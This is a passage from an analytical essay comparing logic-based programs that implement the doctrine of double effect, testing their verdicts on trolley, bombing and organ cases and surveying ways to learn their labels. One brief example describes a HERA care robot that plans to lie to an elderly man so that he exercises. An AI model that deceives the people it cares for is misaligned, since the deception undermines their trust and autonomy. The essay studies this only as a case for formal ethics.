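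Always deleting every occurrence would not work either. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light in the same final state, while deleting one changes it. The test therefore looks for any set of deletions that defeats the goal. With 20 actions that have the same effect, there are more than a million possible sets.

Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan for double effect is co-NP-complete. If a plan uses harm as a means, a short list of effects to delete is enough to prove it, but approving a plan can require ruling out every possible list. No method can be fast in all cases unless P = NP. Checking the utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard and probably harder, because the program must look for better states that other plans could reach. Checking only that each action is acceptable in itself takes time proportional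 to the length of the plan.

They point out that earlier work on machine ethics did not address this combinatorial problem. It does not arise in the trolley cases, where the plan has a single action.

### Harms that the deletion test misses

The large man's death counts as a means because the fact `deadOnTrack` combines where he is with whether he is alive. If the modeller used separate variables for his position and his health, deleting only the death would leave his body on the track and the five would survive, so his death would be a side effect. If the modeller also gave pushing a value of 0, double effect would permit the push. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test would still forbid it, because the test removes the whole person.

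The definition also deletes effects only from actions in the plan, not from automatic events. Suppose a bomb's impact is the agent's action, the civilians die in an automatic event, and their deaths make the enemy surrender. The definition can never count the deaths as a means, because no action in the plan has them as an effect. Sarmiento and colleagues recommend using automatic events to represent deaths, which is good advice for the Paris programs but would prevent the means test here from identifying deaths as a means.

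Condition 4 also misses temporary harms, because it covers only harms that are still present at the end. An agent could plan to take hostages, use the ransom to pay for a hospital and then release the hostages. Lindner and colleagues suggest that modellers add permanent facts to record such harms. The total would then include the captivity, but the record would not count as a means, because deleting it would leave the hostages captive and the ransom paid. The modeller could still forbid the plan by labelling hostage-taking as bad in itself.

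On the other hand, a trivial harm can count as a forbidden means. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes a smart home that would not evacuate people because it used a double-effect rule from HERA, an earlier system that Lindner and Nebel developed with Martin Mose Bentzen. Having the lights on has a value of −1, and people's safety has a value of 10. When there is no daylight, people need the lights to see, so having the lights on becomes a means to their safety, and the rule forbids the evacuation. The planning version has the same weakness, because condition 4 applies to any fact with a negative value, however small.

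The total in condition 5 creates a different problem because it includes people whom the plan does not affect. A plan that kills five people to save one has a total of −4 and is impermissible. If the modeller also lists ten passengers who are safe throughout, with a value of 1 each, the total rises to 6 and the plan satisfies condition 5.

### Rewriting the goal

The person who sets up the planning problem writes the goal, and the planner uses it to search for a plan. A false goal would therefore usually lead to the wrong plan. A label added only for the moral rules lacks this safeguard, and so does a goal written afterwards to evaluate an existing plan.

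Consider a raid that destroys a factory and kills civilians, both as direct effects. The deaths then cause the enemy to surrender. Suppose the raid itself has a value of 0, the factory's destruction 10, the deaths −100 and the end of the war 1,000. Applying the five conditions by hand gives these verdicts:

| Stated goal | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The war is over | Forbidden | The deaths are a means to the goal |
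| The factory is destroyed | Permitted | The deaths are not a means to the goal, and the total is 910 |
| The factory is destroyed, now with a value of 0 | Forbidden | No goal fact is good |

Tying means to goals has an advantage over the 2015 Paris program and F4. If the walker's organs happen to save a stranger, the death counts as a means only if the stranger's recovery is one of the agent's goals. But the permitted raid shows a gap. Destroying the factory is worth far less than the civilians' lives, and the total is positive only because the deaths brought about a peace the agent was not aiming at. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version would forbid this raid under both F3a, which counts only the intended benefit, and F4.

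The planning test cannot distinguish the terror bomber from the tactical bomber at the same factory. Both want peace, which the loss of the factory would bring even without the deaths, so the test permits both raids. Both raids also pass Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's means test, because the factory would still be lost without the civilians. Either system can forbid the terror bomber's raid if the modeller adds the deaths to that bomber's goals or intentions, but a planner can find the raid from the goal of peace alone.

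## Changing one label at a time: how the systems compare

Applying double effect requires judging what the agent's goal is, which harms are means to it, which effects are bad and whether the act is bad in itself. The systems differ in which of these the modeller specifies and which the program computes. The table below also covers HERA, the software library that supplied the double-effect rule for Dennis's smart home. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017), the modeller writes an equation for each consequence (for example, that the walker dies if the agent throws the switch), gives each action and consequence a value, and lists what the agent intends. HERA then classes a harm as a means if reversing it and recalculating would remove a benefit.

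| System | Agent's goal | Means | Bad effects | Bad acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley programs (2007) | Written into the ending | Labelled by hand as `i_kill` or `ni_kill` | Number of deaths | Not tested |
| Counterfactual test | Named in the question | Derived by removing the harm | Named in the question | Not tested |
| ONERA model | Not represented | Written by hand as a relation between facts | Listed by hand | Labelled by hand |
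| Paris, 2015 | Not represented | Derived from the causal chain | Derived from a list of rights | Derived from direct effects |
| Paris, 2017 and 2018 | Written by hand, but double effect ignores it | Derived from the causal chain, which in 2018 stops at choices | Derived from a list of values or rights | Derived from the same list |
| Paris, ACE | Not represented | Derived from the causal chain with the NESS test | Labelled by hand | No rule given |
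| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Derived from a hand-written duty | Derived by removing everyone and everything involved in the harm | Valued by hand | Forbidden by hand |
| HERA | Listed by hand | Derived by reversing the harm | Valued by hand | Valued by hand |
| Planning version (2019) | Taken from the planning problem | Derived by deleting the harm from the plan's actions | Valued by hand | Valued by hand |

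Most of the systems derive which harms are means. All of them need a hand-written list, value or count to identify which effects are bad, and none derives a goal except from another entry about what the agent ought to do or achieve.

### Three changes to the trolley cases

Changing one entry at a time shows how much a verdict depends on it. None of the papers runs the following tests in this form, so the verdicts come from applying the published rules by hand:

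- In *push*, the modeller replaces the collision with two events, one in which the train halts and one in which the onlooker dies.
- In *switch*, the agent diverts the train because they want the walker dead.
- In *switch*, the walker's organs later save a stranger, which the agent neither planned nor expected.

The table assumes that neither pushing nor switching is bad in itself, and that the ONERA modeller writes causal entries to match each story.

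| | Push, collision split | Switch, agent wants the death | Switch, organs save a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect as usually understood | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Trolley programs (2007) | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Counterfactual test | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| ONERA model | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Paris, 2018 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
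| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| HERA | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Planning version (2019) | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

No system gives the usual answer in all three cases, and the ONERA model and the 2018 Paris program don't give it in any.

### Splitting the collision

The 2015 article allows only one automatic event at a time, so the 2018 program is the better one to test. Suppose the modeller replaces its single `crash` event with two automatic events:

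```
effect(halt(G,M), neg(on(train,M))).
effect(die(G,M),  neg(alive(G))).
```

Both occur when the train and group G are on section M, and both have priority over the train running on. Neither has priority over the other, so they happen together.

After the push, the train halts and the onlooker dies at time 2. The halt takes the train off the track, so it prevents the deaths of the five workmen. The onlooker's death ends only the fluent "the onlooker is alive". No other event depends on that fluent, so the death neither causes nor prevents anything. Neither rule about means applies, because no event is both bad and useful any longer. With five people saved and one killed, the total is +4, and the program permits the push.

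A modeller might object that Berreby and colleagues require a priority between events that can block each other, and that the halt removes the train from where it must be for the death to occur. The modeller could instead have the halt injure the onlooker and the death follow one step later, which would not change the verdict.

Berreby and colleagues in Paris noticed a similar problem with a different principle, which forbids an action if its worst single consequence is worse than that of an alternative. In the medical dilemma, this principle treats a drug that kills six groups of five patients the same as one that kills four groups, because no single event kills more than five patients. They commented that whether an effect is broken up influences how the program evaluates it, and they offered a version that adds up all the harm first. Adding up the harm doesn't help determine whether a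 harm is a means, though, because that depends on which event leads to which.

HERA's examples include a case much like the split collision. A boat is sinking because it is overloaded, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest person into the sea. In the model, one equation makes the boat stay afloat if they do this, and another makes the person die. Reversing the death would still leave the boat afloat, so the death is not a means. Lindner and colleagues report that double effect permits throwing the person overboard.

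In the boat model, HERA permits the throw for a second reason. The biggest person would have drowned anyway if the ship had sunk, so under HERA's but-for test the death is not even a consequence of the throw. The verdict does not depend on this, though. If the biggest person alone could have survived the sinking, the death would be a consequence with a value of −1, against +3 for the passengers, but it would still not be a means, and HERA would still permit the throw.

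Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 program forbids the push because of its `i_kill` label. In the rules that Berreby and colleagues quote, neither the train's halt nor the death depends on the other. Berreby and colleagues criticised the label, but it gives the right answer here and their own rule doesn't. Pereira and Saptawijaya's later counterfactual test would permit the push if it were run on the 2007 rules, because the train still stops when the killing is removed.

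Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program also forbids the push under either description, because its test removes the whole person and not only the death.

### Proposed solutions to the closeness problem

The split collision encodes the problem of closeness, and it gives the agent the same excuse as Foot's potholers. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about the terror bomber, who only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. Adding this to the counterfactual program for terror bombing would take one extra rule, so that the enemy is terrorised if the civilians appear dead, and they appear dead if the bombs hit them. Their actual deaths would then have no effects in the program, and the test would class them as a side effect.

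One response is that some harms are so close to the means that they count as the same event. A program could apply this by merging all automatic events that have the same preconditions. The train's halt and the onlooker's death would become one event again, and the program would forbid the push. But it would also merge the destruction of an arms factory with the deaths next door, and so forbid tactical bombing. A modeller could also avoid the rule by delaying the death by one step.

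Another response counts a harm as part of the means if the useful event is certain to bring it about. This would catch the delayed death. However, everything in these simulations is certain, including the side effects. Suppose a modeller adds an automatic event to *switch*, in which the points move after the agent pulls the lever. That event saves the five and also leads to the walker's death, so the program would forbid *switch*.

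Warren Quinn avoids the question of how close the harm is to the means by distinguishing direct from indirect agency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Agency is direct if the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. The harm itself does not have to be useful. The onlooker's presence on the track saves the five and also gets the onlooker killed, so pushing is direct agency however the modeller describes the collision. Throwing the switch is not direct agency, because the walker's presence on the side track saves nobody.

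The narrower reading of Kant that Lindner and Bentzen encoded comes close to Quinn's definition. It covers the onlooker if the modeller writes that the push affects the onlooker. But unlike Quinn's definition, it does not require the onlooker's involvement to contribute to any harm.

A Quinn-style rule would be harder to add to the 2018 Paris program. The program's Kantian rule already uses a relation called `involves`, but as a first approximation, an event involves only the people for whom it is bad. Once the modeller splits the collision, the halt is not bad for anyone, so it doesn't involve the onlooker. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that involvement is more than this.

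A better definition could use preconditions. An agent would be using a person if that person's presence was a precondition both for an event that served the agent's goal and, directly or through later events, for harm to that person. This gives the usual answers for *push* and *switch*. It would also distinguish the two bombers, even in Bennett's version, because bombs cannot make civilians look dead unless civilians are in the city, but they can destroy a factory with nobody next door.

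The modeller could also get around this rule by having the push separately put "a heavy object" and "a person" on the track, with only the heavy object needed to stop the train. The potholers' excuse would then apply to the preconditions instead of the effects.

Quinn's distinction requires a greater benefit to justify harm done through direct agency, but it doesn't ban such harm. A program could represent this by multiplying these harms by some number, which would be one more label for the modeller to choose. If the onlooker's death counted three times, the push would score 5 − 3 = +2 and be permissible. If it counted six times, the push would score −1 and be impermissible, unless there were at least seven people to save.

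Finally, Quinn's category includes people who sacrifice themselves, such as a soldier who falls on a grenade, deliberately using their own body as a shield. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shelly Kagan's argument that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm, so we should say the same of the soldier. If so, double effect cannot explain why the sacrifice is permissible by calling the death a side effect. A program could exempt agents who harm only themselves, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later did, but this adds a principle without solving the closeness problem.

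Some philosophers may prefer to keep a strict account of means and accept its results. The encyclopedia illustrates the difficulty with two operations that save a pregnant woman's life, an abortion and a hysterectomy for cancer. Defenders of the doctrine have traditionally forbidden the abortion and allowed the hysterectomy, but it is hard to see why the death of the fetus would be a means in one case and a side effect in the other. A program can classify the death the same way in both cases, as a side effect or as a means, if the modeller always splits such events or always joins them. To get the traditional answer, the modeller would have to split one and join the other, and nothing in the code justifies that difference.

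### A bystander who wants the walker dead

Like its 2015 predecessor, the 2018 Paris program cannot distinguish between an agent who diverts the train out of hatred and one who does so to rescue people, so it permits both. The 2007 trolley programs, the counterfactual test and the ONERA model also permit both for this reason.

The systems with explicit goals forbid the action if the agent's purpose is to kill the walker, as long as the modeller records that purpose. In HERA, the walker's death goes on the list of intentions, and the principle does not allow the agent to intend anything with a negative value. In the planning version, the death becomes a goal fact with a negative value. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give their own example of two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a human or a dog. One of the cars has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can,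 so double effect forbids it from hitting the dog but permits the other car to.

Their system's output depends on how the modeller records the hatred, because its conditions for double effect refer only to intention. If the modeller wrote that the agent *desires* the walker's death, the program would permit the switch unless a further rule turned that desire into an intention.

Forbidding the switch may not be the right answer. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* mentions an exchange in 2000 between the philosophers Tim Scanlon and Jonathan Dancy on whether an action's permissibility depends on the agent's intentions at all. The car that likes killing dogs shows why somebody might doubt that it does. If the car may not hit the dog, and hitting the human is worse, it has no permissible option, even though everyone would want it to hit the dog. Similarly, it would be strange if a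 bad motive meant that the hateful bystander had to let five people die. We could say instead that throwing the switch is permissible and that the bystander is a bad person.

This would be an awkward defence of a double-effect program, because the doctrine makes intention a condition of permissibility. A program without goals would then implement a different principle from the one in Mangan's list. This other principle, which may still be worth having, forbids bringing about good through harm whatever the agent intends.

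Leaving out intentions avoids the circularity that Knobe's experiments suggest. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many people might say this agent intended the workman's death, but not say the same of an agent who diverts the trolley to save five people. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so the Paris program would class both deaths as side effects. It would forbid saving the flower because a flower is not worth a life. A modeller who has to list intentions by hand could easily let disapproval influence the list.

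A bad motive can also show in what an agent chooses. Suppose the switch could also send the train onto an empty siding. A rescuer would use the siding, but the hateful bystander would still choose the walker's track. The 2018 double-effect rules permit both choices because they evaluate each action separately. HERA and the planning version don't compare alternatives under double effect either.

The doctrine can be stricter than this. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires agents to avoid the bad effect if they can get the good one without it. Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 programs would reject the walker's track, because their preference rule compares the remaining decisions by the number of deaths. A similar rule in the other systems would stop the bystander from killing needlessly, whatever the motive, without requiring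 any information about goals.

### A benefit that nobody sought

The 2018 program makes the same mistake about the organ donor as the 2015 program. With two people on the side track, throwing the switch scores 5 − 2 = +3. If their deaths automatically lead to a transplant that restores a stranger's right to health, the score rises to +4, but the program now forbids throwing the switch.

Coding the transplant as a surgeon's choice would make the switch permissible again, because causal chains in the 2018 program stop at choices. That verdict is correct, but the reason should be that the agent wasn't trying to obtain organs, rather than that a surgeon was free to refuse.

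Recording the agent's goals is not enough to solve the problem. HERA does so, yet it forbids the switch, because its condition on means covers any good effect, as F4 does in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system. The condition also has to refer to the goals, as it does in the planning version by Lindner and colleagues. The Paris program could do the same with its entry for aims:

```
imp(dde,A) :- act(A), aim(A,Goal), good(Goal,_,_),
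              r(S,causes,A,_,Harm), bad(Harm,_,_),
              r(S,causes,Harm,_,Goal).
```

This would replace the rule for harms that cause something good. The rule for harms that prevent something bad would need an entry for what the agent is trying to prevent, and the program doesn't have one.

The new rule would also leave the same gap in the test of proportion as in the planning version. If someone throws the switch to save five people and it kills six, and the organs of the dead save two strangers, the total is 5 + 2 − 6 = +1, so the program would permit the action. To avoid this, the program should count only intended benefits, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do.

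Explicit goals don't help with the split collision. An agent who pushes the onlooker wants the five to survive, whether the collision is one event or two. The modeller could add the onlooker's death to the agent's intentions, and HERA would then forbid the push. But the closeness problem is the question of whether the death should count as intended.

### Are visible labels good enough?

Defenders of these systems can reply that every formal theory needs inputs. The doctrine of double effect doesn't specify which effects are bad or how much a life is worth, so it is unfair to expect a program to work this out. They can add that people can inspect and correct written labels, which they often can't do with a person's intuitions.

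The developers make versions of this argument. Berreby and colleagues want to keep implicit moral information out of the general reasoning engine. Bonnemains and colleagues value formalisation because it shows where the subjective choices are. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes software that can identify the label behind a verdict. For one plan that involves a lie, the software finds that the entry `Bad(lying)` is both a sufficient and a necessary reason why the plan is impermissible.

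In one HERA example, a care robot tries to get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. Lindner and colleagues give his false belief a value of −1 and his health a value of +5. Double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is a means to his health. Anyone who thinks the false belief is harmless can change −1 to 0, and HERA will then permit the lie. This change is useful because the label represents the point in dispute, which is whether deceiving Mr. Smith is bad.

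The defence works well for Alpha, which became permissible when the modeller defined good by a right to life instead of helpfulness, because that definition is openly a moral choice. In Gamma, the deaths no longer count as a means if the transplants are coded as choices, but Berreby and colleagues at least explain in the French article why they coded them as automatic. The defence is less convincing for direct effects, another label that can reverse a verdict. Listing the walker's death as a direct effect of the switch makes throwing the switch bad in itself, but a reader could easily take that entry for an ordinary fact about trains.

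The split collision is harder still, because none of its labels is questionable. The train halts, the onlooker dies, and the program correctly treats the death as bad. A reader could check and accept every entry and still get a verdict that another accurate description would reverse. Software that names the reason for a prohibition would not help, since the program permits the push only because no rule forbids it.

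Inspection also cannot reveal a fact that the modeller left out. Sarmiento and colleagues argue that describing a problem is as difficult as formalising the moral principle, and give the example of compulsory vaccination. A simple description would set personal liberty against collective safety. The moral question changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and again if most of those people are of the same gender or ethnicity. A program that omits these facts could give a bad answer even if its labels are transparent.

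So it is reasonable to let the modeller supply values, but two accurate descriptions of the same events should not lead to different verdicts. ASP offers a way to check for this. A choice rule can make the solver consider both descriptions of the collision:

```
1 { joined ; split } 1.
```

The modeller would make the single crash depend on `joined` and the two separate events depend on `split`, which would give one answer set for each. Berreby and colleagues already define an action as admissible only if the program permits it in every answer set. The push fails this test because the program forbids it when the collision is a single event. The switch passes under both descriptions, so the encoding again gives the usual verdicts.

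However, the check would be too strict for the tactical bomber. If one of the descriptions treated the destruction of the factory and the deaths next door as a single event, the program would forbid the raid in that answer set, which would make the raid inadmissible. The modeller could leave that description out, but would need a reason for treating the effects of a collision as one event and not those of an explosion. The check also covers only the descriptions that someone has thought to write.

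## Attempts to obtain the labels without writing them by hand

A modeller has to write every description of a case by hand before checking whether the verdict stays the same across them. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the wider field, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) name the need to encode all the relevant information, for now only by hand, as a major hurdle for logic-based systems. They also found that nearly half of the papers on "top-down" approaches, which start from an ethical theory as the double-effect programs do, contained no evaluation.

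Instead of someone writing the labels by hand, a program could learn rules from cases that people have already judged or infer an agent's goals from its choices, or a language model could translate a story into logic. Researchers have tried all three on other problems, but there seems to be no published test of any of them on a double-effect program, so how much they would help has to be inferred from those other results.

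### Learning rules from judged cases

Inductive logic programming infers rules from examples with known verdicts. The user supplies the examples, background facts, and "mode declarations", which list the conditions a rule may contain. The learner then searches for rules that give the right verdict on every example.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, used this method to teach a customer-service chatbot which sales talk is unethical. Company codes demand honesty but rarely explain what it requires in a particular conversation. A trainer therefore enters customers' questions, the chatbot's answers and a verdict on each answer, and a learner called ILED revises its rules after each case. The mode declarations allow three conditions: the answer lacks supporting evidence, it spreads a false belief, or it exploits emotions. The first four cases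 go like this:

| Case | What the trainer enters about the answer | Verdict | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls the product a healthy way to lose weight; no supporting evidence | Unethical | Every answer is unethical |
| 2 | Has supporting evidence | Not unethical | An answer is unethical if it lacks evidence |
| 3 | "Without our product you become fat"; exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | No change |
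| 4 | Exploits emotions but does not spread a false belief | Not unethical | An answer is also unethical if it spreads a false belief |

The learner starts with the simplest rule that fits and adds conditions only when a new case requires them. (The new rule should really have appeared after case 3. The trainer entered nothing about evidence there, so the existing rule did not cover it. If a missing entry counted as a lack of evidence, the rule would cover case 3 but would wrongly condemn case 4.)

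The program learns which features make an answer unethical, but it relies on the trainer to identify those features, for example by entering that an answer exploits emotions or spreads a false belief. "Exploits" is a moral term, so this entry already contains part of the moral judgement, as `i_kill` does in Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley programs.

A companion paper by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, criticises Pereira and Saptawijaya for telling their program which killings are intentional. In its own main example, an employee promotes a product as environmentally friendly when this has nothing to do with the customer's question. The background facts state that the phrase is a "sensitive slogan" and that it is not relevant. Given three unethical answers and two acceptable ones, the learner XHAIL derived in 1.671 seconds that irrelevant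 sensitive slogans are unethical.

Learning three rules from three scenarios took 9.391 seconds. XHAIL processes all the examples at once and has to start again whenever new ones arrive, so Dyoub and colleagues expected it to scale poorly and moved to ILED. One of the three rules is meant to protect clients' confidentiality but, presumably because of a misprint, it classes telling a client about their own affairs as unethical if some other client is not authorised to hear about them.

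*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) connects the rules to a live chat. A simple translator turns "ProductX is environmentally friendly" into the fact `environmentally_friendly(productX)`. The program assumes that the remark is irrelevant unless it can derive otherwise, and withdraws its verdict if somebody adds that it is relevant. But the knowledge base already contains an entry that classifies this remark as a sensitive slogan. If no rule applies to an answer, a human expert judges the case and passes it to the learner. Dyoub and colleagues had tried the prototype on only a very small set of examples, and people still had to write the mode declarations. Newer learners have the same limit. In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025), which uses the ILASP system, similar declarations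 determine which rules the learner can consider.

Learning from cases looks more promising for values. Zhong and colleagues describe MedEthEx, an earlier adviser for healthcare workers. For each training case, a biomedical ethicist gave it the best action and estimated how strongly every available action satisfied or violated each duty, on a scale from −2 to 2. The program then learned when one action is preferable to another. A similar program might learn from doctors' judgments how many cures make up for a death. The 2017 Paris program assumes that one is enough. Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can grade duties on such a scale. But the double-effect programs already rely on such numbers, and numbers based on many judged cases would be easier to defend than one modeller's guess.

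A learner cannot work out from judged cases where one event ends and another begins, because every case is already written as a list of events. Suppose a trainer marks *push* as impermissible, with the collision split into a halt and a death, and marks a tactical bombing with the same numbers killed and saved as permissible. The mode declarations allow rules to include conditions on what causes or prevents what, and on which events are good or bad. In both examples, the action causes one event that averts a disaster and another that kills somebody, and neither event leads to the other. No general rule built from these conditions can fit both verdicts. The learner would need a further condition that a person would have to think of first, such as whether the useful event requires the victim to be there.

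The examples would also have to specify which events are choices and what the agent wants. With that information, the learner might learn the rules of the doctrine of double effect, but modellers can already write that part.

### Inferring intentions from choices

Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) note that people can judge an action with both good and bad effects very differently depending on which effects they think the agent intended. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) built a model that infers the agent's intention from what the agent does.

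The model represents a dilemma as an influence diagram, a network with nodes for the agent's decisions, for states of the world and for how much the agent values them. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value. A set of outcomes is intended if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent foresees these outcomes under the best plan.
2. Removing them from the diagram would change which plan is best.
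3. No smaller set of them would have the same effect.

In *switch*, throwing the switch has a small cost, so the agent needs a reason to do it. Removing the five from the diagram removes that reason, so the agent intends to save them. If the walker is removed, the agent still throws the switch, so the walker's death is a side effect. This test checks whether the agent would still make the same choice, whereas Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test checks whether the good effect would still occur.

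The model also covers plans with several steps. In one case, a trolley is heading for one person, and the agent can divert it towards five others, then use a second switch to send it onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible on its own, but the best plan includes both, so the model infers that the agent intends to save everybody. The 2018 Paris program, whose causal chains stop at choices, could use something like this for Gamma, because an influence diagram can treat the drug and the later transplants as one plan. But the modeller still has to decide which nodes are decisions.

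Observers rarely know exactly what an agent values. The model therefore starts with probabilities for different desires, generates many possible agents, computes what each would do, and keeps those that would have acted as the real agent did. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared its results with the answers of 100 people recruited online. The participants read 11 versions of *switch* in which a man called Hank threw the switch, with one, two or five strangers or his brother on each track. They answered whether this was permissible and whether Hank did it to kill the people on one track or to spare those on the other. They also rated whether Hank thought all lives should count equally.

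The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers, or 0.95 with three adjustable parameters instead of five. In every version, participants were more likely to think that Hank was trying to save people than that he was trying to kill them. They most suspected that he meant to kill when the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when it killed his brother.

However, the experiment varied who was on the tracks but not the track layout, so it shows that the model infers desires much as people do but does not test whether it separates means from side effects. For that, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that people consider the loop case less permissible than *switch*. In the loop case, their model classifies hitting the man as intended but killing him as unintended, which is the excuse Foot's potholers gave. It does so because the diagram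 has separate nodes for hitting and killing. If a single node had covered both, removing it would have changed the plan, and the death would have counted as intended. Like the Paris programs, the model takes the boundaries between events as given.

It is more useful for goals, but only if different goals would lead to different choices. In the case of the hateful bystander at the switch, applying the article's probabilities by hand, without the model's random noise, gives a 5% chance that someone who throws the switch to save five strangers also wanted the one stranger dead. That 5% is the starting assumption about how common such a wish is, and it doesn't change because an agent with that wish and an ordinary rescuer would both throw the switch.

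An agent who could have used an empty siding and still chose the walker's track would reveal much more about its intentions. When a terror bomber and a tactical bomber attack the same factory, an observer would need to know something besides their choice to tell their intentions apart, such as whether each would still attack after the civilians had left. Even then, the observer could infer only a probability that the harm was intended, and a double-effect program would need a threshold for treating it as intended.

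### Translating stories into logic programs

Language models could do most of the writing for the modeller. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) gave five models a short guide to ASP and asked them to turn problems in ordinary English into programs. After each attempt, a solver ran the program and returned the output, and the model either revised the program or accepted the result. The problems included logic puzzles, unusual Sudokus, planning tasks and reasoning with exceptions.

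On average, the five models solved 51.3% of the problems by answering directly and 78.0% by writing ASP. Without revisions, they solved only 54.6% with ASP. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 93.9%. All five date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

ASP worked especially well for rules with exceptions. One benchmark asks whether a conclusion holds in every answer set, which is also how Berreby and colleagues decide whether an action is admissible. Without the guide, models writing ASP got 92.9% of these questions right. Models writing for an SMT solver, which uses classical logic, got 35.8%, barely better than guessing. It also makes sense to have a solver compute the answer sets. In *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025), language models worked them out themselves, and exact matches fell from 26% for programs with two answer sets to 21% for those with three.

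The remaining errors matter more for ethics than the averages do. Ishay and Lee sorted the failures of the four stronger models on the logic puzzles and Sudokus:

| What was wrong with the final program | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| It did not compile | 360 | 18 |
| It ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| It had no answer set | 116 | 104 |
| It had a wrong answer set | 117 | 127 |

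Revision removes nearly all the syntax errors but hardly any of the mistakes in meaning. A program with a wrong answer set still runs without an error, so the model has to detect the mistake by comparing the output with the original problem. Across all the benchmarks, 5% of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, as were 37% of those that the weakest model accepted. Without the guide, the models also made persistent mistakes in describing actions and their effects, which make up most of a domain description. Ishay and Lee's earlier system translated into an action language, a notation designed for such descriptions, but they focused mainly on planning problems.

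The closest work on moral cases is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), in which the language model Gemma-4 31B extracts dilemmas from texts and encodes them for an SMT solver. The model is prompted to state the facts of the situation and two competing duties, which should contradict each other if possible, for example by requiring X and not-X. This format can represent a conflict between duties, but it does not require a sequence of events, so it provides no causal chain in which a harm could be a means.

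A model that translates stories into double-effect programs would probably get the obvious effects and values right, such as that trains move and that deaths are bad. It could also copy a goal that the story states, as in "she pushed him to save the five". If the story doesn't state a goal, any goal the model supplies is a guess, based on less evidence than an observer who can watch several choices would have.

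Event boundaries could depend on the wording of the story. "The collision kills the man and stops the train" suggests one event, while "the train stops when it hits him, and he dies" suggests at least two. The 2018 Paris rules forbid the push under the first description and may permit it under the second. Wording could also affect what is encoded as a choice. "Surgeons transplant the organs" suggests an action, while "the patients receive the organs" could become an automatic event. Both programs would compile and produce an answer set, and comparing the output with the story wouldn't help, because both match it. A bad translation of a Sudoku can be caught by checking the output against the known solution, but there is no such reference for the number of events in a collision.

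Language models might be more helpful as a source of alternative descriptions. A modeller could ask one for ten encodings of the same story, likely more than one person would think of, and have the solver check whether the verdict holds in all of them. As a first experiment, researchers could paraphrase *push*, *switch* and the bombing cases without changing what happens, have a model translate each version, and count how often the double-effect verdict changes. They would not need to agree on where events begin and end, because if two versions of the same story get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong.
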